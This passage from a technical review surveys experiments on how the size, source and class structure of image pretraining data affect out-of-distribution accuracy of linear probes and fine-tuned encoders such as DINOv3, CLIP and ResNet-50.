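| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 200 |
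| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them | 200 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and rooms | 113 |

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch mainly test diversity shift, since a probe trained on photographs has seen few drawings. ObjectNet is more relevant to correlation shift because it separates objects from their usual surroundings, but it also shows them from unusual angles. Three of the test sets have fewer classes than ImageNet, so subtracting their scores from overall ImageNet accuracy doesn't give a true accuracy gap, though changes in this difference from one encoder to the next are still informative.

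### Linear probes on recent encoders

*DINOv3* (2025) introduces a self-supervised encoder of the same name and compares linear probes on it with probes on earlier encoders, three of which come from the same family of methods.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Parameters | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 1.1 billion | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
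| Web-DINO | 2 billion | 7 billion | 85.9% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |

The probe made 9% fewer errors with DINOv3 than with DINOv2 on both the standard, in-distribution ImageNet test and ImageNet-V2. The reduction was larger on four other out-of-distribution sets: 17% on ImageNet-Sketch, 28% on ImageNet-A, 38% on ObjectNet and 53% on ImageNet-R.

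On ImageNet-V2, the two accuracies rose together much as they did in older models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this line to a set of earlier ImageNet models:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{V2}}) = 0.9225\,\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}) - 0.4896,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$. For DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy of 87.3%, the line predicts 78.4% on ImageNet-V2, and for DINOv3's 88.4% it predicts 80.0%. Their effective robustness is therefore about 1.1 and 1.4 points. Roughly twelve times as many images and six times as many parameters barely moved it.

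Web-DINO was pretrained on about 14 times as many images as DINOv2 and has a much larger network, yet its probe did worse on every test except ObjectNet. Unlike DINOv2 and DINOv3, it was pretrained on uncurated images.

An experiment in *DINOv3* suggests that the selection of pretraining images matters. The paper compares networks trained on different selections from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images, using a fifth of the full training schedule. Training on the raw pool gave 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 70.3% on ObjectNet. A subset of 1.7 billion images, balanced across visual concepts, gave 85.4% and 72.3%. Images selected for their similarity to existing datasets gave 86.7% and 70.7%, a much larger gain on ImageNet than on ObjectNet. The final mixture, which also included ImageNet, gave 87.2% and 72.8%. It improved on the raw pool by about 2.5 points on both benchmarks, so the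 gap between them was almost unchanged. The networks may not have seen most of the raw pool in such a short schedule, so the experiment is better evidence about the content of a dataset than about its size.

Probes on two recent image-text encoders, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, scored within 2.3 points of DINOv3 on all six tests in the table. The encoders processed more than 40 billion image-text pairs in training, but that figure includes repeats and so overstates the size of their pretraining datasets.

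### Objects without their usual neighbours

Higher accuracy on these variants doesn't show that a probe relies less on context. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, test this directly by comparing how well models recognise an object among its usual neighbours and among unusual ones. They use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled categories of object. For each pair of categories, they compare how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance. The score, called NPMI, can be written as

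$$\mathrm{NPMI} = \frac{\log a + \log b}{\log t} - 1,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of images that contain each category, and $t$ is the share that contain both. The score is zero if the categories are independent and 1 if they always appear together. If each category appears in 10% of images and both appear in 5%, the score is about 0.54. Toasters and microwaves have a high score, toasters and cars a low one, and toasters and giraffes never appear together in COCO.

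This is close to a pure test of correlation shift. The neighbours are a spurious feature because the same categories of neighbour occur in both kinds of scene, but with different objects.

Gairola and colleagues trained a linear probe on an 86-million-parameter version of DINOv3 to recognise the COCO categories. They measured its performance with F1, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms. On real photographs, the probe scored 71.8 for objects with typical neighbours and 63.2 for objects with atypical ones. Since the atypical photographs might be harder for other reasons, they also generated 5,523 synthetic scenes with controlled neighbours. On these scenes, the probe scored 63.5 and 39.6, a gap of 23.9 points. The gap grew to 37.2 points with four neighbours in the scene.

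In the models Gairola and colleagues tested, more pretraining data did not narrow the gap between typical and atypical scenes, and larger networks narrowed it without closing it. On real photographs, the gap for zero-shot classification was 9.5 points for CLIP, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about 2 billion pairs from LAION-2B, a public web collection. The wider gap may not mean heavier reliance on context, because a better encoder could have improved on typical scenes without getting worse on atypical ones. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that more pretraining images alone make features less sensitive to context.

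The synthetic images do not seem to be the main problem. In a check on an early version of the scenes, people found 98.3% of the target objects when the targets appeared alone and 97.3% when they appeared with neighbours never seen beside them in COCO. A fully fine-tuned DINOv3 found 98.0% of the targets when they appeared alone and 67.0% when they appeared with such neighbours.

New training data also helped less when the encoder was frozen. With full fine-tuning, pasting generated objects into the training photographs eliminated the 22.2-point gap that standard training left on the synthetic scenes. Similar changes had little effect on a linear probe. A probe can only reweight the features it receives, so it may be unable to separate an object from its neighbours if the encoder has mixed them.

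### A hundred fine-tuned models

The broadest comparison of pretraining datasets uses full fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 public models on datasets from DomainBed and on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, holding out one domain of each dataset for testing. Most of the models were pretrained on between about 1.4 million images (ImageNet-1K) and 14 million (ImageNet-22K). The researchers mostly avoided models pretrained on billions of images, whose pretraining data might have included the test images.

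In the main comparison, the best model reached 96.7% accuracy on PACS and 87.4% on Office-Home, while the published results for an ordinary ResNet-50 were 88.1% and 62.7%. The best specialised training algorithm raised the ResNet-50 results to only 89.1% and 64.7%, so the choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

These gains combine the effects of several changes. The best model on both datasets, ViT-large, is a transformer with 304 million parameters pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Other results from Naganuma and colleagues show how much accuracy can rise without more pretraining images. The first two networks below both used only ImageNet-1K.

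| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-base | Best model, with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.8% (gap 13.6) | 93.5% (gap 4.3) | 96.7% |
| Office-Home | 60.5% (gap 28.5) | 77.2% (gap 15.2) | 87.4% |
| VLCS | 73.9% (gap 11.4) | 77.9% (gap 9.2) | 82.2% |
| DomainNet | 57.0% (gap −4.8) | 69.5% (gap −5.5) | 77.8% |

ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network with 89 million parameters, accounts for more than half of the improvement on three of the four datasets. It also cuts the accuracy gap by two thirds on PACS and by nearly half on Office-Home, so a smaller gap is not a sign of more pretraining data. The DomainNet gap is negative because the held-out clip art was easier to classify than the mixture of domains used for training. The ResNet-50 figures are lower than the headline figures on most datasets because Naganuma and colleagues ran these networks themselves, with one fixed set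 of training settings.

Their comparisons within one architecture are better evidence about pretraining data. They plotted the accuracy of several ConvNeXt and ViT networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and on a larger ImageNet collection, and found that the larger collection substantially raised out-of-distribution accuracy. The plots don't give exact figures. The larger collection also has many more classes, as with the two versions of Swin-B, so the extra images may not explain the whole gain.

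Camelyon17 adds little evidence about the effect of pretraining dataset size because all the models exceeded 90% accuracy at the held-out hospital, which left little room for differences. Larger models tended to do slightly better, but this is a result about model size.

Naganuma and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They sorted predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

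$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions. If a model is 90% confident in 100 predictions and 70 are right, those predictions have an error of 0.2. Models with larger pretraining datasets had lower calibration error on the held-out domains.

Calibration bears on correlation shift because the outputs of a model that is well calibrated in every domain relate to the labels in the same way everywhere. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that larger pretraining datasets may therefore help models learn more stable features. Their evidence is indirect, because calibration error also tends to fall when a confident model becomes more accurate, and because they measured the outputs of fine-tuned models, not frozen features.

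### How fine-tuning can distort good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* uses a simple linear model to explain why full fine-tuning can do worse than a probe on unfamiliar data. The prediction is $v^\top B x$, where $x$ is the input, the matrix $B$ is the encoder and the vector $v$ is the classifier on top. The argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining has produced a good encoder, so a suitable $v$ would give accurate predictions for all inputs.
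2. The downstream training data vary only in some directions. Fine-tuning changes the features along those directions, but leaves them unchanged along any direction perpendicular to all the training inputs, because the gradient there is zero.
3. The classifier usually starts from random or zero weights. It and the encoder change together until their combination fits the training data.
4. The final classifier suits the changed features. For inputs in new directions it receives the old, unchanged features, and its predictions are wrong.

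Suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, the pretrained encoder produces one feature, $x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in all the training examples. A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 2, which is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and changes both the multiplier and the encoder's weight on $x_1$. With very small training steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But the encoder's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the model predicts $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. Stopping early would not help, because the multiplier never gets closer to 2 than 1.25.

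More generally, the paper proves that as the pretrained encoder approaches the ideal one, the out-of-distribution error of the probe becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning:

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{ood}}(\text{probe})}{L_{\mathrm{ood}}(\text{fine-tuning})} \to 0.$$

The proof assumes that the new data include directions absent from training, which resembles diversity shift. It doesn't cover correlation shift, where a familiar background starts to appear with different labels, and freezing the encoder doesn't protect against that.

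The paper also tests the prediction with real encoders, including CLIP and the self-supervised MoCo-v2. The accuracies below are all out of distribution.

| Training data → test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL (small object photographs) | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 (a re-creation) | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of each class) | 60.7% | 63.2% |
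| Living-17 (new subtypes of each animal) | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| DomainNet (sketches → other styles) | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| Satellite images (North America → Africa and Europe) | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2 | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% |

The probe was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests, averaging 66.2% to fine-tuning's 59.3%. Fine-tuning was more accurate only on the two re-created test sets, which closely resemble their training data. In distribution, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and the probe 82.9%. Two classifiers that start from the same encoder and pretraining data can therefore differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose out of distribution.

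Further checks supported the explanation. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images about 13% further than those of out-of-distribution images. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network moved both sets of features far less and gave the highest average out-of-distribution accuracy, 68.9%. When the pretrained features were weaker, as with the older MoCo-v1 encoder, full fine-tuning could outperform a probe out of distribution. A larger pretraining dataset that improves the features could therefore help a probe more than a fully fine-tuned model.

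These experiments date from 2022, but frozen encoders remain competitive. *DINOv3* reports that an object detector with a frozen encoder scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same categories in six unfamiliar settings. A detector with another recent encoder, PEspatial, which was fully fine-tuned, scored 65.3 and 64.0. The two systems also use different encoders and detectors, so freezing may not explain the difference in scores.

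### Effective robustness over the course of training

Evaluating a model only at the end of training can miss a benefit that the pretraining data provided earlier. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the downstream data. They found that pretrained models gained effective robustness early in fine-tuning and then lost it, even as in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising. Models trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness.

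Andreassen and colleagues took ResNet-101 networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 increased with the fraction of JFT, then levelled off. They suspect it levelled off because all the networks were pretrained for the same number of steps, too few to make full use of the largest fractions. Because the fractions were random samples of one collection, this experiment isolates the effect of dataset size better than a comparison of ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-22K does.

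This advantage had often disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. A large JFT-pretrained network fine-tuned on ImageNet retained no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but it retained some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Evaluations of fully fine-tuned models could therefore show an effect of dataset size on one test but not on another.

Freezing the encoder doesn't necessarily preserve effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rose only temporarily during training, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. Similarly, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP lost effective robustness when they trained a linear probe on it. Andreassen and colleagues also tested a JFT-pretrained network zero-shot, by matching JFT classes to ImageNet ones, and it had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP. Training any classifier on ImageNet,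 even a linear one, seems to remove much of the advantage.

This is consistent with the experiments in which probes beat full fine-tuning. A probe can be more accurate than a fine-tuned model on out-of-distribution images and still do no better than the baseline predicts from the probe's in-distribution accuracy.

An intermediate round of training can also hide the effect of pretraining data. Andreassen and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K with and without intermediate fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The extra step lowered peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10 by about one point. In Naganuma and colleagues' comparison, most of the public models with larger pretraining datasets had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K before the final fine-tuning, which could have reduced the benefit of the larger datasets.

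### Large losses after fine-tuning on small datasets

In some experiments, encoders pretrained on larger datasets were less accurate after fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark built from eight variants of ImageNet. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight.

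In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP models with the same architecture, ViT-B/32, on Stanford Cars, a dataset with 196 types of car. They then tested the models on ImageNet and its eight variants, using class names to classify the images, as in zero-shot use.

| Pretraining pairs | ImageNet, before → after | Average over variants, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (LAION-100M) | 52.5% → 43.9% | 38.6% → 28.6% |
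| 400 million (LAION-400M) | 59.6% → 14.2% | 42.6% → 9.2% |
| 2 billion (LAION-2B) | 66.6% → 6.8% | 48.7% → 4.8% |

The models with more pretraining data were more accurate before fine-tuning but much less accurate afterward. They were fine-tuned to identify cars but tested on ImageNet's thousand classes, where accuracy also collapsed on ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore measures how much of its earlier ability a model loses, rather than the usual accuracy gap. The text encoder's class vectors may also have stopped matching the altered image features, in which case a new linear probe could have recovered some of the accuracy.

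Hwang and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns a new task. They propose that forgetting is worse with larger pretraining datasets, especially if the fine-tuning dataset is small. Results on the main benchmark give this some support. After fine-tuning on one ImageNet variant, average accuracy on the others fell by 7.3 points with pretraining on LAION-100M, 23.8 with LAION-400M and 33.0 with LAION-2B. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B model on fewer ImageNet images also caused a larger drop.

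Overfitting seemed an unlikely cause of the losses, since the models that lost most learned the downstream data more slowly than a model that lost little. The unusual style of the drawings and sketches couldn't explain the losses either, because fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs also caused them. One layer of the network changed especially much, but freezing it increased the average loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points, and the cause of the collapse remains less clear than the conditions under which it happens.

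Other results suggest that dataset size is at most part of the explanation. With the same LAION-2B data, average accuracy fell by 37.4 points for a ViT-B/16 but only 16.9 for a ConvNeXt. Training settings mattered even more. For another LAION-2B ViT-B/16, a different optimiser with a much lower learning rate reduced the drop from 38.1 points to 4.8. The collapse, which supervised models did not show, mostly disappeared under those settings, although LAION-2B and OpenAI's CLIP data still gave the least robust ViT-B/16 models.

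Forgetting may be a separate problem from the loss of effective robustness. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not reduce the loss of effective robustness.

Accuracy changed little when Hwang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the last layer. Before adaptation, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B averaged about 60% on the eight variants, compared with 42% for one pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. Training only the last layer left them at about 58% and 42%, while full fine-tuning left them at about 22% and 43%. The encoder with the larger pretraining dataset was therefore more accurate when frozen but less accurate after full fine-tuning. Both encoders had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K before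 the experiment, so these were not the original pretrained features.

### What public encoders can show about dataset size

Results from public encoders can disprove simple rules about dataset size. Web-DINO shows that more images don't always improve a probe, and the ConvNeXt results show that the accuracy gap can narrow without more images. DINOv3 also shows that frozen features can achieve high out-of-distribution accuracy.

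These comparisons are much less useful for estimating how much of a gain comes from dataset size. DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in its images, network size, training schedule and training method. A change in network size alone might produce a similar pattern. *DINOv3* lists linear-probe results for two supervised transformers, ViT-G with about 2 billion parameters and ViT-22B with 22 billion, both pretrained on 3 to 4 billion images. The larger one was only 0.5 points more accurate on ImageNet, but on the harder images in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A it was 4.7 and 5.0 points more accurate.

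Comparing more published encoders won't separate the effect of dataset size from the effects of network size and training length if developers keep giving their largest networks the most data and the longest training. A statistical adjustment for network size would depend on a few unusual models, such as large networks trained on small datasets. Comparing models with the same architecture is better, but even CLIP and OpenCLIP differ in the source and filtering of their image-text pairs. To isolate dataset size, researchers need to pretrain the same network on random subsets of different sizes from one collection, and decide whether to fix the number of training steps or increase it with the data.

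## Controlled experiments on the size and content of image pretraining data

When researchers pretrain encoders themselves and change only the number of images, downstream accuracy usually rises with more images. Effective robustness also rose with dataset size in some experiments that started from small datasets, but it stayed the same in experiments with tens of millions of image-text pairs, where the source of the images mattered much more.

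Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and use networks that are small by current standards. Two studies from 2025 also test networks on unfamiliar combinations of familiar features, which is closer to testing correlation shift. No experiment in this section measures correlation shift in frozen features while varying only dataset size.

### Random subsets of ImageNet and iNaturalist

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found the clearest effect of size. Their downstream task was iWildCam, identifying 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs. The in-distribution test uses the same cameras as the training data on different days, and the out-of-distribution test uses other cameras. They chose iWildCam because Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining improved robustness more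 there than on other tests.

They pretrained several kinds of convolutional network on random subsets of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi. The subsets ranged from 5,000 to 150,000 images, divided equally among 1,000 classes. They then fully fine-tuned each network on about 130,000 iWildCam photographs and, for each subset, fitted a line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution performance.

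Pretraining on smaller subsets gave lower effective robustness. Pretraining on 25,000 images still gave a clear advantage over training from scratch, even though the fine-tuning dataset was about five times as large. With 5,000 images, or five per class, there was no advantage.

Networks pretrained on more images also trained for longer, because every network made 90 passes over its pretraining data. Counting repeats, the smallest subset gave 450,000 training examples and the 150,000-image subset gave 13.5 million. Longer training could explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Andreassen and colleagues saw a similar rise in their JFT experiment, which fixed the number of training steps.

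The gain on iWildCam also seems to level off. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million and 400 million image-text pairs, which fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Even the larger dataset, with about 300 times as many examples as ImageNet, brought no visible gain in effective robustness. This comparison is less controlled than the one between subsets, because CLIP also differs from the ImageNet networks in training method and sometimes in architecture.

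On many other shifts, pretraining has no such effect. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one style of image from DomainNet and tested them on the others. For most pairs of styles, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed about the same line as networks trained from scratch. The main exception was the shift from infographics to sketches, where pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet images gave no gain, subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 images gave similar, modest gains, and the full dataset gave a much larger one.

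It's also unclear what kind of shift the larger subsets helped with. If iWildCam resembles Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset with a large diversity shift, the larger subsets may have helped the model handle unfamiliar locations without making it rely less on spurious features.

### Classes, labels and image sources

Ramanujan and colleagues also changed the content of the pretraining data while controlling its size.

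| What varied | What stayed fixed | Effective robustness on iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | The images | Slightly lower with 232, about the same down to 37, lower again with 17, but still above training from scratch with 5 |
| More classes, or more images per class | 60,000 or 300,000 images in total | No difference |
| 4, 8 or 12 subclasses within each of 16 broad classes | Labels and total number of images | No difference |
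| Only animals or only objects | About 600,000 images each | About the same |
| ImageNet or iNaturalist | 150,000 images, 1,000 classes | About the same |
| Images generated by Stable Diffusion | 150,000 images, 1,000 classes | About the same as real photographs |
| Computer-generated fractals | 150,000 images, 1,000 classes | Much lower, but above training from scratch |

The result for animals and objects is surprising because iWildCam contains only animals. Some of the object photographs also show animals, but in a check on relabelled ImageNet images, only 1.1% had both kinds of label. Pretraining on animals gave slightly better performance overall than pretraining on objects, but not higher effective robustness.

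A larger dataset did not make up for every difference in content. Natural-looking images gave much more robustness than ten times as many fractals. The generated photographs also did slightly worse than real ones when Ramanujan and colleagues increased both to more than a million images. They suggest that the generated images are less varied and tend to show centred, uncluttered objects.

The effect of merging ImageNet's classes depended on the test. On iWildCam, it mattered less than removing images, but on the shift from infographics to sketches, merging them into 232 classes removed nearly all the benefit of pretraining. The number of classes could therefore affect comparisons such as the one between the two Swin-B encoders, where the larger dataset also had many more classes.

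### Data sources and dataset size in CLIP

Experiments on CLIP extend the comparison to millions of image-text pairs. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources:

| Source | Where the pairs come from | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million |
| LAION | Web pages collected by Common Crawl | 15 million |
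| Shutterstock | A stock-photograph site | 15 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 12 million |
| RedCaps | Selected Reddit forums | 12 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million |

They tested the models zero-shot on ImageNet and four of its variants. For each source, they varied the number of pairs and the length of training to get models with different accuracies, then fitted a line through those accuracies.

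All six sources gave about the same line on ImageNet-V2, but the lines differed on the other variants. Shutterstock was best on ImageNet-Sketch, while RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

Within a source, more pairs mostly moved a model along its line. A simple example shows what this does to the accuracy gap. Suppose the line for one source is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ood}}) = \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{id}}) - 1,$$

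and the line for a second source is the same except that it subtracts 0.5.

| In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution, first source | Accuracy gap | Out-of-distribution, second source | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20 points | 29% | 11 points |
| 60% | 36% | 24 points | 48% | 12 points |
| 90% | 77% | 13 points | 85% | 5 points |

More data from the first source raises both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The gap between them widens at first and then narrows, although the relation between the two stays the same. Changing the source adds 12 points of out-of-distribution accuracy at 60% in-distribution accuracy. Reporting only the gap could therefore make more data appear to harm or improve robustness, depending on how accurate the models already are.

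Nguyen and colleagues combined YFCC and LAION to test whether a second source adds robustness. With 7.5 million pairs from each, the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy fell between the lines for the two sources alone. Changing the proportions while keeping the total at 15 million pairs moved the line smoothly between those two. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the equal mixture of 15 million, so doubling the dataset had no visible effect on effective robustness. Adding the weaker source made the model less robust than training on the stronger one alone.

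Fang and colleagues (2022) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Fang's team attributed CLIP's robustness mainly to its varied training data, and found that dataset size, captions and the training objective mattered much less. But Fang's team used only two datasets, one with fewer than a million images.

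In an appendix, Ramanujan and colleagues tested size more directly by training CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million image-text pairs from a LAION collection, with the same total amount of training. When used zero-shot, all the models followed about the same line on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-Sketch. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that the effect of size might only appear over a much wider range of sizes.

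These results are compatible with the gains on iWildCam. The iWildCam subsets were hundreds of times smaller, and 5,000 images may be too few to learn general features. The models were also adapted differently. The CLIP results don't transfer directly to linear probes. CLIP lost nearly all of its effective robustness in Radford and colleagues' linear probe, so differences between sources might also shrink or disappear in a probe.

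### The tunnel effect in frozen features

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained linear probes on frozen features from each layer of 64 networks to test the tunnel effect hypothesis, which Masarczyk and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to the hypothesis, a large network splits into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, produce features from which a linear classifier can separate the classes. The later layers, called the tunnel, compress those features and discard information that other tasks may need.

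The likely cause is neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a class move towards a single point. This makes the original task easy for a linear classifier. But if "bird" is one of ten pretraining classes, the last layers may no longer separate gulls from herons, and a probe for bird species will do badly. A network trained on many classes has to preserve more distinctions between images.

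Harun and colleagues tested the probes on datasets such as flowers, aircraft, pets and birds. To measure the loss, they compared the accuracy $a_p$ of a probe on the last layer before the network's own classifier with the accuracy $a_m$ of a probe on the best layer:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

If a probe reaches 60% accuracy on the best layer but 45% on the last, $r$ is 75%. Developers usually take frozen features from the last layer, so a low $r$ means these features are much worse than those from the best layer.

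One set of experiments separated the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images. It used an 11-layer convolutional network and 32 × 32 pixel images from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Classes | Images per class | Total images | Accuracy retained ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 29.6% |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 68.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 79.6% |
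| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 74.3% |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 78.0% |
| 100 | 700 | 70,000 | 77.2% |

Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 while keeping the total at 10,000 images raised retained accuracy by 50 points. Using seven times as many images with 100 classes made no clear difference. Results were similar for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small photographs with 50,000 training images each. Retained accuracy was 35.8% after pretraining on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 73.4% after pretraining on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

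Retained accuracy is a ratio, so it can stay flat while accuracy rises, as it did here. Probes generally became more accurate on the other datasets when the network was pretrained on more images per class. A larger dataset improved the features but did not reduce the share of useful information that the last layers discarded.

Higher resolution also weakened the tunnel effect. Average retained accuracy rose from 68.6% with 32 × 32 pixel images to 78.4% with 224 × 224 pixel images. Harun and colleagues had expected this because larger images contain detail at more scales, which could give later layers useful features to learn. In one pair of 17-layer networks, the tunnel began at layer 9 with small images and at layer 13 with large ones. The later features of the high-resolution network also varied in more independent directions, a sign of less compression. Random crops and flips of the training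 images also raised average retained accuracy, from 64.3% to 78.4%.

The effect is weak in most widely used encoders. Of eight public encoders pretrained on ImageNet, six retained at least 95% of their best accuracy, while the other two, both ResNet-50 networks, retained 82% and 86%. Comparisons that use only the last layer of a ResNet-50 may therefore underestimate what the network has learned.

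The large effect of class count seems to contradict Ramanujan and colleagues, who found no effect when they fixed the number of images. But they fine-tuned the whole network, which could rebuild information that the last layers had discarded, while a linear probe can't recover it. They also measured effective robustness on one task. Harun and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean datasets unlike the pretraining data, and they trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. Their results show how useful frozen features are for a new task but leave open whether a probe loses less accuracy when that task's data change. They suggest studying datasets with planted biases in future work.

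### More distinct images with the same computing budget

Larger datasets often come with longer training. Hammoud, Das and colleagues (2024), in *On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning*, separated the two by fixing the total number of images that a network processes, including repeats:

$$C = N \times E,$$

where $N$ is the number of distinct images and $E$ is the number of passes over them. They call $N/C$ the diversity of the data, so in their work "diversity" means dataset size relative to the budget. It says nothing about how varied the images are.

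In their first experiment, each network processed 50 million images during pretraining, counting repeats. That allowed 1,000 passes over all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, or 10,000 passes over 5,000 of them. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with seven self-supervised methods and trained linear probes on CIFAR-100 itself. Every method did better with more distinct images. With SimCLR, which learns to match two altered versions of the same image, accuracy was 38.0% with 5,000 images, 50.1% with 25,000 and 58.6% with 50,000. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, going from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised accuracy by 12 points, but doubling the dataset to 100,000 added only one more.

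In this experiment, the extra images came from the same distribution as the downstream task. Hammoud and colleagues then tried images from elsewhere, adding 65,000 images to 65,000 from ImageNet-100 without increasing the training budget. More images of the same 100 classes improved a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet-100, whether from ImageNet or from web searches. Images of other classes lowered it slightly, by about one point from 72.3% for SimCLR. With a fixed budget, each added image reduces the training time spent on the others, so adding less relevant images can lower accuracy.

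A much larger difference in size produced a similar result. Hammoud and colleagues compared pretraining on subsets of ImageNet to pretraining on 98 million photographs from YFCC, again with a fixed budget. The network saw each YFCC photograph once and each image in the full ImageNet set about 77 times. The accuracies below are for linear probes on a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers | Pets | Places | Food |
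|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 from ImageNet | 56.9% | 43.0% | 82.3% | 73.9% | 45.4% | 59.9% |
| 1.28 million from ImageNet | 64.5% | 46.4% | 84.6% | 79.5% | 48.8% | 68.0% |
| 98 million from YFCC | 57.3% | 37.2% | 76.6% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 62.1% |

The YFCC encoder did worse than the encoder pretrained on all of ImageNet on every task except the scene classification task Places. On cars, flowers and pets, it also did worse than the encoder pretrained on only 128,000 images. Hammoud and colleagues also tried subsets of YFCC from 0.1% to 100%, and ImageNet accuracy levelled off as the subsets grew, so more YFCC photographs would probably not have closed the gap at this budget.

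One pass over 98 million images may be too little training to benefit from them all, which is an important limit on this conclusion. Each probe's training and test data also came from the same dataset, as in the work of Harun and colleagues, so the results don't show how dataset size affects the accuracy gap.

### New combinations of familiar features

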